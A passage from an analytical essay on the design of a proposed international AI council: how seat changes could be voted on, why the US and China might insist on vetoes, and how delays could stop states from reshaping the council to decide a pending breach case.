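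Under the timber rule, changing the AI council's seats could require the votes of two thirds of the five leading states and two thirds of the other 115, or four votes from the five and 77 from the rest. The United States and China could block a change together, but neither could alone. If each insisted on its own veto over seats, the council might still be able to grow. The permanent members of the UN Security Council had such a veto and still accepted the council's enlargement in 1965, which left all their privileges in place.

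No method of allocating seats would help if either of the two leading AI states refused to let a majority find it in breach, because that state would be objecting to the council's power to judge it. Scher and colleagues' draft gives both countries a veto for this reason. The veto would let them block every adverse finding, so the organisation could do little to restrain them, but without them as members it could do little to restrain AI development. Negotiators would have to choose between these weaknesses or hope that one of the two governments changed its position.

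### Changing the council during a case

States accused of a breach have a particular interest in stable rules. If the council's composition could change easily, an accused state could claim that its opponents had chosen who would judge it. A formula and fixed review dates would meet much of this objection, since everyone would know years ahead when the council might grow. Ordinary elections also change who hears a case, as they do every year at the IAEA.

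Changing the seats deliberately to win a pending case would be more serious. Suppose the council of 20 rejected a finding of breach by 11 votes to 9. If the finding's supporters had 80 votes in the conference, they could add five seats, elect five allies and win the next vote by 14 to 11. A guilty state's friends could use the same method to defeat a finding that was about to pass by 11 to 9.

A coalition that controlled two thirds of the conference could often get its way through ordinary elections, so making amendments easier would add less to its power than the example suggests. But elections replace members gradually and by region, whereas adding several seats could change the majority at once.

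Banning seat changes while any case was open would be the simplest protection, but a state that opposed enlargement could easily abuse the ban by lodging a complaint or prolonging an investigation. Iran's dispute with the IAEA first reached the Security Council in 2006 and was back there in 2026, so such a ban might have delayed enlargement for much of that time.

A delay would work better. New seats could take effect at the first regular election held at least two years after the vote, and their occupants could be barred from voting on any case in which inspectors had already reported a breach. Adding seats would then no longer change the result of such a case. The council would have two sets of voters for a time, which would be awkward. In the example, 20 members would decide the old case and 25 would decide everything else, and lawyers would argue about whether new evidence had started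 a new case.

The delay would also postpone legitimate changes. If a state that had become important in AI was missing from the council during an emergency, the members could invite it to take part as a non-voting participant, but they could not give it a vote for two years. Shortening the delay for emergencies would not solve the problem, because the majority would decide what counted as an emergency.
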